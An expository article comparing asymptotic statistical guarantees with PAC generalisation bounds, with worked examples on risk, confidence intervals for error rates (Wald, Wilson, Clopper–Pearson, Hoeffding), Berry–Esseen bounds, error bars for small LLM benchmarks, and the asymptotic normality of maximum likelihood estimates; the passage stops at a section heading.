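# Asymptotic statistical theory and PAC generalisation bounds: what each guarantees for parametric and non-parametric learners

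## What a guarantee about a learner says

A learner is a procedure that takes examples and returns a rule for predicting new cases, or an estimate of some unknown quantity. Methods for fitting a line through measurements and for training a spam filter are both learners. Two bodies of theory describe how well a learner will do. Asymptotic statistics describes how an estimate behaves as the number of examples grows without limit, for one fixed source of data. Its typical result is that the distribution of the estimation error, multiplied by the square root of the number of examples, approaches a normal distribution. PAC ("probably approximately correct") theory bounds the error at a stated number of examples and a stated confidence, for every source of data in a stated set.

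Asymptotic theory grew out of maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter value under which the observed sample is most probable. R. A. Fisher set out the method in 1922 but admitted that none of his proofs were as rigorous as he wanted. *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood* (Stigler, 2007) describes how Harald Cramér gave a rigorous treatment with explicit conditions in 1946, and how Lucien Le Cam proved in 1953 that an estimator can have a smaller limiting variance than maximum likelihood only at a negligible set of parameter values. The theory behind PAC bounds began in Russia in the 1960s. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out when the observed frequencies of a whole family of events converge together to their probabilities, and published the full result in 1971. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave his definition of learning from examples in 1984. According to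 *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Warmuth and Haussler combined his work with Vapnik and Chervonenkis's in 1989.

### Risk, excess risk and generalisation gap

Both theories usually assume that an unknown probability distribution P generates examples and that the learner receives a sample of n independent draws from it. In *Statistical Learning Theory*, von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) specify that P stays the same over time and that labels may be partly random. They give drug discovery as a case where the assumptions fail. Chemists choose which compounds to test, so the labelled compounds are not a random sample of anything, and guarantees that rest on independent draws no longer apply.

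A loss function ℓ(z, f) measures how badly predictor f does on example z. For classification the usual choice is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one; for regression it is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Then:

risk: R(f) = E[ℓ(Z, f)], the expected loss on a fresh example Z from P

empirical risk: Rₙ(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(Zᵢ, f), the average loss on the sample

We cannot compute R(f) because P is unknown, but we can compute Rₙ(f), and empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the predictor in some class that minimises it. The excess risk of a learner is its risk minus the smallest risk in a stated comparison class. The generalisation gap of a predictor f is R(f) − Rₙ(f). The phrase "generalisation error" is best avoided because people use it for both the risk and the gap, as Hsu (2020) points out in *Discussion on generalization and margins*.

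A small classification problem, adapted from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, shows how far apart these quantities can be. Let X be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let the label be +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, whatever X is. No rule can beat "always answer +1", which has risk 0.10. Now draw 20 examples and suppose that three of them carry the label −1. The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new point the label of the closest example, so it reproduces the sample perfectly. If the three odd examples are the closest ones for 15% of the interval, the rule errs 10% of the time on the rest and 90% of the time there, for a risk of 0.85 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.22. (Averaged over samples, the share is 10% and the risk is 0.18.)

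For regression, let X be the weight of an object and Y the force it takes to drag it across a rough surface. Say Y = 2X plus independent noise of variance 1, and X² averages 4. A learner that fits a line through the origin and gets a slope of 2.1 has risk 1 + (0.1)² × 4 = 1.04. Suppose its average squared error on the sample was 0.90.

| Predictor | Empirical risk | Risk | Excess risk over the best possible | Generalisation gap |
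|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always +1 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Always −1 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Line with slope 2.1 | 0.90 | 1.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

A learner's excess risk within a class is measured against the best predictor in that class. A learner restricted to constant predictions of the dragging force might find the best constant, and so have zero excess risk within its class, but still predict badly. The approximation error is how much worse the best predictor in the class does than the best possible predictor, and the estimation error is how much worse the learner does than the best predictor in the class.

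### Parametric and non-parametric learners

A parametric learner chooses among predictors described by a fixed, finite number of real parameters. Logistic regression is the standard example for two-class problems. With labels 0 and 1 and d input variables, it models the probability of label 1 as 1/(1 + exp(−θ·x)), where θ is a list of d weights. The number of weights does not depend on the sample size n. The loss on one example is the log loss, log(1 + exp(θ·x)) − yθ·x. Minimising its average over the sample gives the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), so logistic regression is ERM with log loss.

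The effective complexity of a non-parametric learner grows with the sample. Nearest neighbours keeps every example, and each new one can add another piece to the prediction rule. The k-nearest-neighbour rule limits this growth by taking a majority vote among the k closest examples. With k = 1, the prediction can change between any two neighbouring examples, while with k equal to the sample size n, it is the same everywhere.

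Under this definition, a neural network with a fixed architecture counts as parametric even if it has a thousand weights for every example, so the label alone is a poor guide to how much data a learner needs. Classical statistics also uses "parametric" in a stronger sense, where the analyst assumes that P itself belongs to a family with finitely many parameters. For example, an analyst can run logistic regression on the assumption that the true log-odds are linear in x, or without that assumption, to find the best linear rule. Standard learning theory makes no such assumption about P.

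### The order of the quantifiers

Let θ(P) be the target parameter, for instance the one whose predictor has the smallest risk under P, and let θ̂ₙ be the estimate from n examples. The asymptotic guarantee for a single parameter has this form:

for each P in a set 𝒫, and each t: Pr( √n (θ̂ₙ − θ(P)) / σ(P) ≤ t ) → Φ(t) as n → ∞

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and σ(P) is a spread that depends on P. The arrow means that, for each fixed P and each tolerance, the two sides differ by less than the tolerance once the sample size n exceeds some N, which may depend on P.

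In the PAC form n and the failure probability δ are fixed, and P moves. Write f̂ₙ for the learner's output and F for the comparison class:

for each n and δ, and every P in 𝒫: Pr( R(f̂ₙ) − min over F of R(f) ≤ ε(n, δ) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The bound ε(n, δ) does not depend on P, so the same value holds for every distribution in the set. If the set contains every distribution, the guarantee is distribution-free. Inverting the bound gives a single sample size N(ε, δ) that is large enough for every distribution in the set.

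In the asymptotic statement, the sample size N can depend on the distribution P, whereas the PAC statement needs a single N that works for every P. The PAC requirement is much more demanding, and meeting it requires restricting the predictors. For binary classifiers with no assumption on P, a PAC bound can shrink to zero only when the comparison class has finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

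A learner is universally consistent if its risk converges to the best possible under every distribution P, as k-nearest neighbours does when k grows slowly enough with the sample size n. Universal consistency does not give a PAC bound, because the sample size N needed to reach a given accuracy still depends on P. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi warn in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory* that any consistent algorithm can behave arbitrarily badly on a finite training set.

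PAC learnability does imply consistency. *Learning Distributions from Multiple Data Providers* (2026) gives a short proof for distribution estimation, and the argument carries over to prediction. For each positive whole number s, take a PAC learner with accuracy parameter and failure probability both equal to 1/s. Given n examples, run the learner with the largest s ≤ n that needs at most n examples. As n grows, s grows without limit, so for any fixed P both the error bound and the probability of exceeding it go to zero.

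### What an O_p rate leaves open

Statisticians often report a rate in the form "excess risk = O_p(1/n)", pronounced "big-O in probability". This is an asymptotic statement, though it looks like a finite-sample one. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) defines it to mean that, for every δ, there are a constant C(δ) and a threshold N(δ) such that, for all n ≥ N(δ), the excess risk is at most C(δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. The notation does not specify C(δ) or N(δ). Excess risks of 1/n and 1,000,000/n are both O_p(1/n), but at n = 10,000 they equal 0.0001 and 100.

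An O_p statement also leaves the dependence on δ unspecified. C(δ) might grow like log(1/δ) or like 1/δ, which are about 6.9 and 1,000 at δ = 0.001. The difference matters when many guarantees must hold at once. Suppose an analyst splits the data into K bins and fits a separate predictor in each. If every bin has a PAC bound, the analyst can set each failure probability to δ/K, and all K bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. If the bounds depend logarithmically on δ, this adds only a log K term. A separate O_p statement for each bin does not support this step when K grows with n.

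One of van der Laan's own examples is sparse linear regression, where only s of p candidate variables matter and the noise has variance σ². Under standard conditions on the inputs, the excess risk is at most of order σ² s log(p/δ)/n. With p = 1,000, cutting the failure probability δ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 raises the logarithm from 11.5 to 16.1, which increases the bound by about 40%. The matching O_p statement, σ² s log(p)/n, does not show this dependence on δ. The PAC version here leaves out a universal constant, so it does not give a numerical bound either, but that constant does not change with n, δ or P.

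Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, shows how little a limit constrains an estimator at finite n. His example is an estimator that equals 42 when n is below ten billion and equals the MLE otherwise, so it has the same limiting distribution as the MLE. He quotes Le Cam's remark that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n". Asymptotic formulas still often work well, and Geyer advises treating them as a heuristic and checking them by simulation on the case at hand. His simulations of an animal-breeding model showed that the formulas needed a bias correction with 500 individuals and none with 2,000, which the limit theorem could not have shown.

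### Before the data, after the data, and in the limit

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 candidate classifiers, fixed in advance, and will pick the one with the fewest errors on n = 10,000 labelled examples. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) proves that for M predictors and a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor satisfies R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + √(log(M/δ)/(2n)). With δ = 0.01, the square-root term is 0.024 for the engineer's classifiers.

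Before seeing any examples, the engineer can use a two-sided version of this bound to promise that, with probability 99%, the chosen classifier's risk will be within 0.05 of the lowest risk among the thousand, whatever P is. The bound does not guarantee that the risk itself will be low, because if all thousand classifiers do little better than chance, the excess risk is small but the risk is close to 50%.

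Once the data are in, the bound gives an absolute figure: if the selected predictor made errors on 9.6% of the sample, its risk is at most 12%. The 99% describes the procedure, and is the share of samples on which a bound computed this way holds. Alquier calls this kind of bound empirical and notes that it does not show whether more data would lower the 12% or whether these predictors can do no better. Answering that question requires a bound relative to the best predictor in the class, which he calls an oracle bound.

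Other guarantees, such as universal consistency, hold only in the limit. The usual 95% confidence interval for a logistic regression weight is a mixed case, and probably the one that misleads most often. The analyst computes it from the data in hand, but theory guarantees its nominal 95% coverage only as n goes to infinity.

The theories also tend to bound different quantities, with asymptotic results mostly concerning the error of a parameter and PAC results the excess risk or the generalisation gap. In the dragging-force example, a slope error of 0.1 produced an excess risk of 0.04, because the excess risk is the squared slope error times the average of X². Where the risk is also roughly quadratic around its minimum, a parameter error that shrinks like 1/√n gives an excess risk that shrinks like 1/n. Alquier's bound shrinks like 1/√n, but it bounds the generalisation gap, so its slower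 rate doesn't show that PAC theory is loose.

A small gap does not imply a small excess risk. The rule "always −1" has a gap of 0.05 and an excess risk of 0.80. Nor does a small excess risk imply a small gap. Hsu describes a weighted nearest-neighbour rule, from work with Belkin and Mitra in 2018, that always fits its training data perfectly, but whose risk converges to the best possible under regularity conditions on the inputs. On the interval example, with its 10% of odd labels, the excess risk of such a rule goes to zero while its generalisation gap goes to 0.10. No valid bound on the gap can fall below 0.10 there, however large the sample, so the rule's success cannot be explained by showing that its gap is small.

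## The simplest case: an error rate estimated from a test set

Risk is easiest to estimate when the predictor is fixed before it is tested. In held-out testing, an engineer trains a classifier, fixes it, and runs it on n fresh labelled examples that were not used in training. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, the n test losses are independent, and each equals 1 with probability R, the classifier's risk. The empirical risk Rₙ is the average of these losses.

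The same intervals for R apply however the engineer made the classifier, whether it is a logistic regression with five weights, a nearest-neighbour rule or a neural network with a billion weights. The engineer has to hold out n labelled examples that could have been used for training, and the interval is valid for only one predictor, not for the best of many.

### Two intervals for the same error rate

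The central limit theorem supplies the usual interval. If independent draws have mean R and finite variance σ², then √n (Rₙ − R) converges in distribution to a normal law with mean 0 and variance σ². Abraham de Moivre published the coin-tossing case in 1738. A loss that is 0 or 1 has variance R(1 − R), so for large n

Pr( |Rₙ − R| ≤ 1.96 √(R(1 − R)/n) ) ≈ 0.95

The square root still contains the unknown R. By Slutsky's theorem, replacing R with a consistent estimate doesn't change the limiting distribution. Using Rₙ gives the normal, or Wald, interval, Rₙ ± 1.96 √(Rₙ(1 − Rₙ)/n). With 100 errors in 1,000 examples, the square root is 0.0095 and the interval is 10% ± 1.9 percentage points.

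Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, gives an interval that holds at every n. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* has the general form. For losses between 0 and 1 it reduces to

Pr( |Rₙ − R| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

To prove the bound, let D be the sum of the n deviations, each a loss minus R. For any λ > 0, D ≥ nt exactly when exp(λD) ≥ exp(λnt). Markov's inequality bounds the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches c by its mean divided by c, so P(D ≥ nt) is at most E[exp(λD)] / exp(λnt). Because the losses are independent, the expectation is a product of n factors, one for each deviation. Each deviation has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1, so its factor is at most exp(λ²/8), whatever its distribution. The resulting bound, exp(nλ²/8 − λnt), is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). The same bound holds for deviations in the other direction, which gives the factor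 of 2 in the two-sided bound.

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives a half-width of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 this is 0.043, so the interval is 10% ± 4.3 percentage points. The engineer can calculate this half-width before collecting any examples, because it depends only on n and δ.

Hoeffding's interval is 2.3 times as wide as the normal one. A factor of 1.67 comes from variance. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every R, including R = 50%, where the loss has standard deviation 0.5, while at R = 10% the standard deviation is 0.3. The remaining factor of 1.39 comes from the exponential bound, which uses √(2 ln 40) = 2.72 where the normal interval uses 1.96. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, notes that nobody improved the inequalities until 1995, when Michel Talagrand inserted missing factors into two of them. The engineer would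 need about 5,300 examples to reach ±1.9 points with Hoeffding's formula.

For a loss that is always 0 or 1, an interval with a guarantee at finite n can be about as narrow as the normal interval. The number of errors follows a binomial distribution exactly, and the Clopper–Pearson interval (derived below) uses that fact. For 100 errors in 1,000, it runs from 8.2% to 12.0%, against 8.1% to 11.9% for the normal interval, and its coverage is at least 95% at every n and every R. Hoeffding's interval is 2.3 times as wide as the normal one here, but its formula is easy to invert by hand and works for any loss between 0 and 1. Better intervals exist for those losses too. According to *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026), Romano and Wolf constructed one in 2000 that is valid at every sample size and also asymptotically efficient.

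### Twenty correct answers out of twenty

Suppose a model answers all 20 test questions correctly. The estimated accuracy is 1, the estimated variance is 1 × 0 = 0, and the normal interval runs from 100% to 100%. Taken literally, this interval means there is no uncertainty about the model's accuracy after only 20 questions.

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, used the binomial distribution instead. Their interval contains every accuracy under which a score at least as high as the observed one has probability at least 2.5%, and so does a score at least as low. A model with 80% accuracy gets 20 out of 20 with probability 0.8²⁰, about 1.2%, so the interval excludes 80%. A model with 90% accuracy does so 12% of the time, so the interval includes 90%. The lower end a solves a²⁰ = 0.025, which gives 83.2%, and the upper end is 100%. Hoeffding's lower end,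 100% − √(ln 40/40) = 69.6%, is also valid, but it includes accuracies such as 75%, under which a perfect score has probability 0.3%.

*Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) explains that the Clopper–Pearson interval is "exact" in the sense that its minimum coverage over all accuracies is at least the nominal level, here 95%. Coverage cannot equal 95% at every accuracy, because the number of errors is a whole number and so coverage jumps as the true accuracy varies. For most accuracies, coverage is above 95%, so the interval is wider on average than it needs to be.

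E. B. Wilson's 1927 interval keeps the normal approximation but computes the standard error from each candidate accuracy a instead of from the observed score. The interval contains every a for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of a. A perfect score therefore no longer implies zero variance. The lower end for a perfect score is n/(n + 1.96²), which is 83.9% for n = 20. For the same result, a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior on the accuracy runs from 83.9% to 99.9%.

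| Interval (95%) | 100 errors in 1,000: error rate | 20 correct out of 20: accuracy | Coverage at finite n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (Wald) | 8.1% to 11.9% | 100% to 100% | No guarantee |
| Wilson | 8.3% to 12.0% | 83.9% to 100% | Close to 95% on average, no floor |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 8.3% to 12.0% | 83.9% to 99.9% | 95% on average over the prior |
| Clopper–Pearson | 8.2% to 12.0% | 83.2% to 100% | At least 95% |
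| Hoeffding | 5.7% to 14.3% | 69.6% to 100% | At least 95%, for any loss between 0 and 1 |

A good model often gets a perfect score on a small test set. If the true accuracy is 99%, the model gets 20 out of 20 with probability 82%. The normal interval misses the true accuracy whenever this happens, so its coverage is at most 18%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) computes coverage at n = 20 across all true proportions. The normal interval's coverage averages 85.1% and falls close to 0 when the true proportion is near 0 or 1, while the Wilson interval's coverage averages 95.3%.

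However large the test set, the normal interval fails when the true error rate is small enough. With n = 1,000 and a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, the model makes no errors 90% of the time, and the interval again collapses to a point that misses the true rate. *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level*, a set of notes on hypothesis testing, applies the same construction to the t-test, the standard test of whether a mean is zero. Let each draw equal p with probability 1 − p and −(1 − p) with probability p, so that the mean is exactly zero. With probability (1 − p)ⁿ every draw equals p, the sample variance is zero, and the test rejects the true hypothesis. Choosing p = 1 − c^(1/n) makes that probability equal to c, for any c below 1 and any n. The normal interval's limiting guarantee therefore holds for each fixed error rate, but no sample size is large enough to make it hold approximately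 for all error rates at once.

Statisticians already know about these problems. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, called the normal interval's coverage chaotic and said the usual textbook rules about when it is safe are misleading. They recommended Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one for small n. Yet Kahouadji (2025), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals*, found that the overwhelming majority of introductory and intermediate textbooks still teach the normal interval. He favours Agresti and Coull's adjustment, which adds two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures and then applies the normal formula. For 20 successes out of 20, this gives an interval of 80.6% to 102.7%, where the lower limit is sensible but the upper limit is impossible.

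### How far off is the normal approximation?

The central limit theorem gives no way of telling whether 1,000 examples are enough. The Berry–Esseen theorem does, and so it connects the two kinds of guarantee. Take independent draws from one distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let β = E|X − μ|³/σ³, a measure of how lopsided or heavy-tailed a draw is. Then for every n and every x,

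| Pr( √n (X̄ₙ − μ)/σ ≤ x ) − Φ(x) | ≤ Cβ/√n

where X̄ₙ is the sample average, Φ is the standard normal distribution function and C is a universal constant.

Vershynin (2026), in *Two Friendly Proofs of the Berry-Esseen Theorem*, explains where the rate comes from. The classical proof compares characteristic functions, the averages E[exp(itX)], because these multiply when independent variables add. When each factor is expanded in powers of t, the terms up to t² match those of a normal variable because the mean and variance match. Each scaled draw leaves a third-order remainder proportional to β/n^1.5, and n of these add up to β/√n. The expansion works only for t near zero, so the proof first replaces the step function that indicates whether the sum is below x with a smooth slope whose Fourier transform vanishes outside a small interval.

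The 1/√n rate for the error of the normal approximation cannot be improved in general. In n tosses of a fair coin, the chance of exactly n/2 heads is about 0.80/√n, so the distribution function of the count jumps by that much at the centre. The normal distribution function is continuous, so on one side of the jump it must be off by at least half the jump, or about 0.40/√n.

Calculating a numerical bound requires a value for C. *The Berry–Esseen constant*, an online record of the known bounds, lists upper bounds that fell from 0.82 in 1967 to 0.4690 in 2013. Carl-Gustav Esseen showed in 1956 that C cannot be below 0.4097. *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026) proves that 0.4097 works for all distributions once n passes a threshold that does not depend on the distribution. The threshold, which He and Cheng did not try to reduce, is roughly exp(10¹⁷),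 a number with about 43 quadrillion digits, so the guarantee is useless in practice even though it is uniform and gives an explicit sample size. Whether 0.4097 works for every n is still open in general, but Schulz had already proved that it does for two-valued data, such as the correct or incorrect predictions used to estimate an error rate.

For an error rate R, β = (R² + (1 − R)²)/√(R(1 − R)). At R = 10% this is 2.73, and with n = 1,000 the bound is 0.4097 × 2.73/31.6 = 0.035. This error can occur at each end of a two-sided interval, so the theorem guarantees that an interval of ±1.96 true standard errors covers with probability at least 95% − 7.1% = 87.9%. The actual coverage, computed from the binomial distribution, is 94.9%. The bound is valid but loose, and it doesn't include the error from estimating the standard error.

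The Berry–Esseen bound is more useful for what it shows about small error rates. When R is small, β/√n is close to 1/√(nR), so the accuracy of the normal approximation depends on n only through the expected number of errors, nR. At R = 0.1% and n = 1,000, nR is one and the bound is 0.41, which is too large to be useful. For a classifier that makes 2 errors in 1,000, the normal interval is −0.08% to 0.48%, while the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.02% to 0.72%. An engineer who has to keep the error rate below 0.5% would accept the classifier on the first interval and reject it on the second.

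### Small benchmarks for language models

Test sets of a few dozen examples have become common again because good questions for strong large language models (LLMs) are expensive to write. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, mention a mathematics competition with 15 problems and a benchmark built from 75 data-science contests. They assume that evaluations should come with error bars and ask which ones to use.

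Their main experiment simulated evaluations so that the true accuracy was known. They drew 100 accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 test sets at each of four sizes (N = 3, 10, 30 and 100), 80,000 in total. They repeated this with five random seeds. On every test set they built intervals at 100 nominal levels from 80% to 99.5%, and they counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy.

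The normal interval's coverage was well below the nominal level at small N. At N = 100, the largest size tested, a nominal 95% interval still covered only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers many times and takes the interval from the spread of the results, also did badly, even with 10,000 resamples. When every observed answer is correct, every resample is also perfect, so the interval has zero width. Wilson's interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior came close to the nominal level at every N. The Clopper–Pearson interval's coverage was higher than nominal.

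The simulation drew accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian interval assumes as its prior, which makes the interval's average coverage correct by construction. Bowyer and colleagues checked other distributions and found that the Bayesian interval generally did no worse than the normal interval and often did better. Averaging also hides poor coverage at particular accuracies. At N = 20, Wilson's interval covers a true accuracy of 99.2% only about 85% of the time, because a single mistake pushes its upper end below the truth. An evaluator who needs guaranteed minimum coverage, for example for a safety threshold, should use the wider Clopper–Pearson interval.

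Real benchmarks also break the assumption of independent draws. Several questions may concern one passage of text, and a model that misreads the passage gets many of them wrong together. In simulations of this kind, a standard correction for clustering did not give the normal interval the right coverage at small sizes, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage throughout. Hoeffding's inequality and Clopper–Pearson also require independence, so the guarantees of both can fail. In the extreme case of 100 passages with 10 questions each, where every passage is all right or all wrong, the 1,000 questions give only as much information as 100 independent ones, and Hoeffding's half-width rises from 4.3 points to 13.6.

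For one model on independent questions, they recommend Wilson's interval or the Bayesian one, both of which take a few lines of code. They recommend Bayesian intervals for comparing two models, for clustered questions and for scores that are not simple averages. They do not dispute that the normal interval works with thousands of examples, but they decline to name a size at which it becomes safe. The Berry–Esseen calculation supports that decision, because the normal interval has the same problems on a benchmark of 1,000 questions as on a small one if the model makes only two mistakes.

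### What "distribution-free" still assumes

Hoeffding's interval holds for every distribution of examples, but it requires the loss to lie between 0 and 1. Some such restriction is necessary, as Bahadur and Savage proved in *The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (1956). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a modern version of the result. Suppose a procedure turns n independent draws into a set C that contains the mean with probability at least 1 − α, for every distribution on the real line with a finite mean. Then for every such distribution and every number y, C contains y with probability at least 1 − α. So C has infinite expected length, even when the distribution is well behaved.

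The proof uses events so rare that the sample will probably miss them. Suppose 1,000 draws come from a distribution P with mean 0. Now suppose P is altered so that, once in a million draws, the value is 100 million. The new mean is 100. With probability 99.9%, a sample of 1,000 contains no such value, and in that case it has the same distribution as a sample from P. The procedure must cover 100 at least 95% of the time under the altered distribution, so it must do so at least 94.9% of the time under P. Making the rare value rarer and larger, while keeping the mean at 100, shrinks the 0.1% gap toward zero. The same argument works with any number in place of 100.

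Requiring a finite variance does not help, because the altered distribution has one too. Collecting the data in stages and choosing when to stop does not help either, since the original theorem, restated in Chen (2023), *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, allows for this. A limit that the analyst knows in advance does help. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, altering one millionth of the distribution moves the mean by at most one millionth. A known bound on the variance or a higher moment also works, as *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) explains. *Can we have it all?* (2025) uses moment restrictions to adjust the normal interval so that it covers at every n, and the adjustment becomes negligible as n grows. Rare huge values barely move quantiles. Conformal prediction, which covers a new outcome rather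 than a mean, exploits this by working with ranks.

Squared error and log loss are never negative but have no upper limit, so a rare huge value can only raise the mean. We can therefore put a lower confidence bound on a learner's risk R: by Markov's inequality, a single loss L gives R ≥ 0.05 L with probability at least 95%. But without a further assumption, the theorem rules out a useful upper bound, which is the one that matters. If the line fitted to the dragging-force data has an average squared error of 1.04 on 1,000 fresh objects, we cannot use those objects alone to certify that its risk is below 2, or even below 2,000.

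Engineers often respond by clipping the loss at some maximum B, which makes Hoeffding's half-width B times larger. For log loss clipped at 10, it is 0.43 at n = 1,000. The interval then covers the average clipped loss and leaves out the part of the risk that clipping removed, which comes from rare, very large errors.

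## Asymptotic theory: the limiting distribution of a parametric estimate

In large samples, the error of a fitted parameter is very nearly an average of n independent terms, one for each example, so the central limit theorem gives it a normal limit. This holds even though the estimate itself is usually not an average. The weights of a logistic regression, for example, have no formula, so software has to search for the values that minimise the average log loss.

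A model here is a family of probability densities f(x|θ), where θ is a list of d real numbers. With the log loss −log f(x|θ), the MLE θ̂ minimises the empirical risk Rₙ(θ). We assume for now that the model is correct, meaning that the data come from f(x|θ₀) for some true value θ₀.

A help desk counts its calls in each of n hours. The Poisson model, which is standard for counts, gives x calls the probability e^(−θ)θ^x/x!, where θ is the mean number of calls per hour. The log loss is θ − x log θ plus a term without θ, and its derivative is 1 − x/θ. This derivative averages to zero over the sample when θ equals the sample mean, so the MLE is the sample mean. The central limit theorem applies directly because this estimate is an average. If the true mean is θ₀, each count has variance θ₀, so √n(θ̂ − θ₀) converges in distribution to N(0, θ₀), the normal law with mean 0 and variance θ₀, and the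 general theory must give the same limit.

### From the sample to a normal limit

The argument begins with consistency, meaning that θ̂ converges to θ₀. For each fixed θ, the law of large numbers makes Rₙ(θ) converge to R(θ). The true value minimises R, because

R(θ₀) − R(θ) = E[log( f(X|θ)/f(X|θ₀) )] ≤ log E[ f(X|θ)/f(X|θ₀) ] = log ∫ f(x|θ) dx = log 1 = 0

The inequality holds because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). The difference R(θ) − R(θ₀) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution at θ is from the true one.

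Convergence at each θ does not prove that the minimisers converge, because Rₙ might have a deep dip far from θ₀ that moves as n grows. A full proof has to rule this out. Stanford University's lecture slides *Asymptotic normality* describe consistency as often the hardest part of the argument. According to notes from the University of Toronto, many authors avoid the difficulty by assuming enough regularity to ensure consistency.

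Once θ̂ is close to θ₀, calculus takes over. Write ∇ for the gradient, the list of d partial derivatives, and ∇² for the Hessian, the d × d matrix of second derivatives. The gradient of Rₙ is zero at its minimum, so a Taylor expansion around θ₀ gives

0 = ∇Rₙ(θ̂) ≈ ∇Rₙ(θ₀) + ∇²Rₙ(θ₀)(θ̂ − θ₀)

and solving for the error gives

√n(θ̂ − θ₀) ≈ −[∇²Rₙ(θ₀)]⁻¹ √n ∇Rₙ(θ₀)

The right-hand side no longer contains θ̂. It contains two averages over the sample, both taken at the fixed point θ₀. By the law of large numbers, the average Hessian converges to H = ∇²R(θ₀). The gradient of the loss on one example has mean zero at θ₀. If G is its covariance matrix, the central limit theorem makes √n ∇Rₙ(θ₀) converge to N(0, G). Slutsky's theorem combines the two limits:

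√n(θ̂ − θ₀) → N(0, H⁻¹GH⁻¹)

When the model is correct, G and H are equal. With one parameter, the proof starts from the fact that ∫ f(x|θ) dx = 1 for every θ, so the first and second derivatives of the integral are both zero. The second derivative of log f is f″/f − (f′/f)². The term f″/f averages to ∫ f″ dx = 0, which leaves −E[(log f)″] = E[((log f)′)²]. The left side is H and the right side is G. Their common value is the Fisher information I(θ₀), and the limit becomes

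√n(θ̂ − θ₀) → N(0, I(θ₀)⁻¹)

Geyer (2003), in *5601 Notes*, calls this "arguably the most important equation in theoretical statistics", because it describes the behaviour of an estimator for which we may have no formula. For the Poisson model, the second derivative of the loss is x/θ², which averages to 1/θ, so the limiting variance is θ₀, in agreement with the direct calculation. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)), and the theorem gives the normal interval for an error rate.

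### What each condition does

Stanford University's *Consistency and asymptotic normality of the MLE* (2016) and lecture notes from McGill University list conditions under which the proof works. Each condition supports a particular step.

| Condition | What it does in the proof | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability: different values of θ give different distributions | Makes θ₀ the only minimiser of the risk | Two inputs are always equal, so the data determine only the sum of their weights |
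| Interior optimum: θ₀ is not on the edge of the allowed set | Makes the gradient zero at θ̂ | A normal mean cannot be negative and is in fact 0, so the estimate is exactly 0 half the time |
| Smoothness: the log density has three derivatives, with the third under control, and the range of possible data does not depend on θ | Makes the remainder of the Taylor expansion negligible and allows differentiation under the integral | Data are uniform between 0 and θ, and the MLE is the largest observation |
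| Finite variance of the gradient | Lets the central limit theorem apply | Least squares when the noise has infinite variance |
| Invertible Hessian H | Lets us solve for the error θ̂ − θ₀ | The mean of a normal variable is θ³ and θ₀ = 0, where the risk has no curvature |
| Fixed dimension d | Makes the errors in all entries of the Hessian vanish together | The analyst adds one weight for every five examples |

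A failed condition does not always make the estimate worse. In the uniform case, the largest observation approaches θ at the rate 1/n, much faster than 1/√n. University of Washington's *Lower Bounds for Estimation* gives an average error of about 0.74θ/n for a slightly corrected version. However, the normal approximation fails, so the usual standard error is no longer valid. Models with a singular Hessian, such as mixtures and neural networks, need a separate theory.

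Fixed dimension is the condition that modern practice most often strains. Ostrovskii and Bach (2018), in *Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance*, say that requiring a fixed d makes the classical theory harder to use in modern settings. Any data set has one n and one d, so nobody can observe whether d is fixed as n grows. In practice, what matters is whether n is large enough compared with d.

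The theorem may also not apply to the estimate that software returns. McGill's version concerns some solution of ∇Rₙ(θ) = 0, which exists with probability tending to one, but an optimiser may stop at a different solution. Geyer notes that in some models the global maximum of the likelihood is inconsistent, although a local maximum is optimal.

### When the model is wrong

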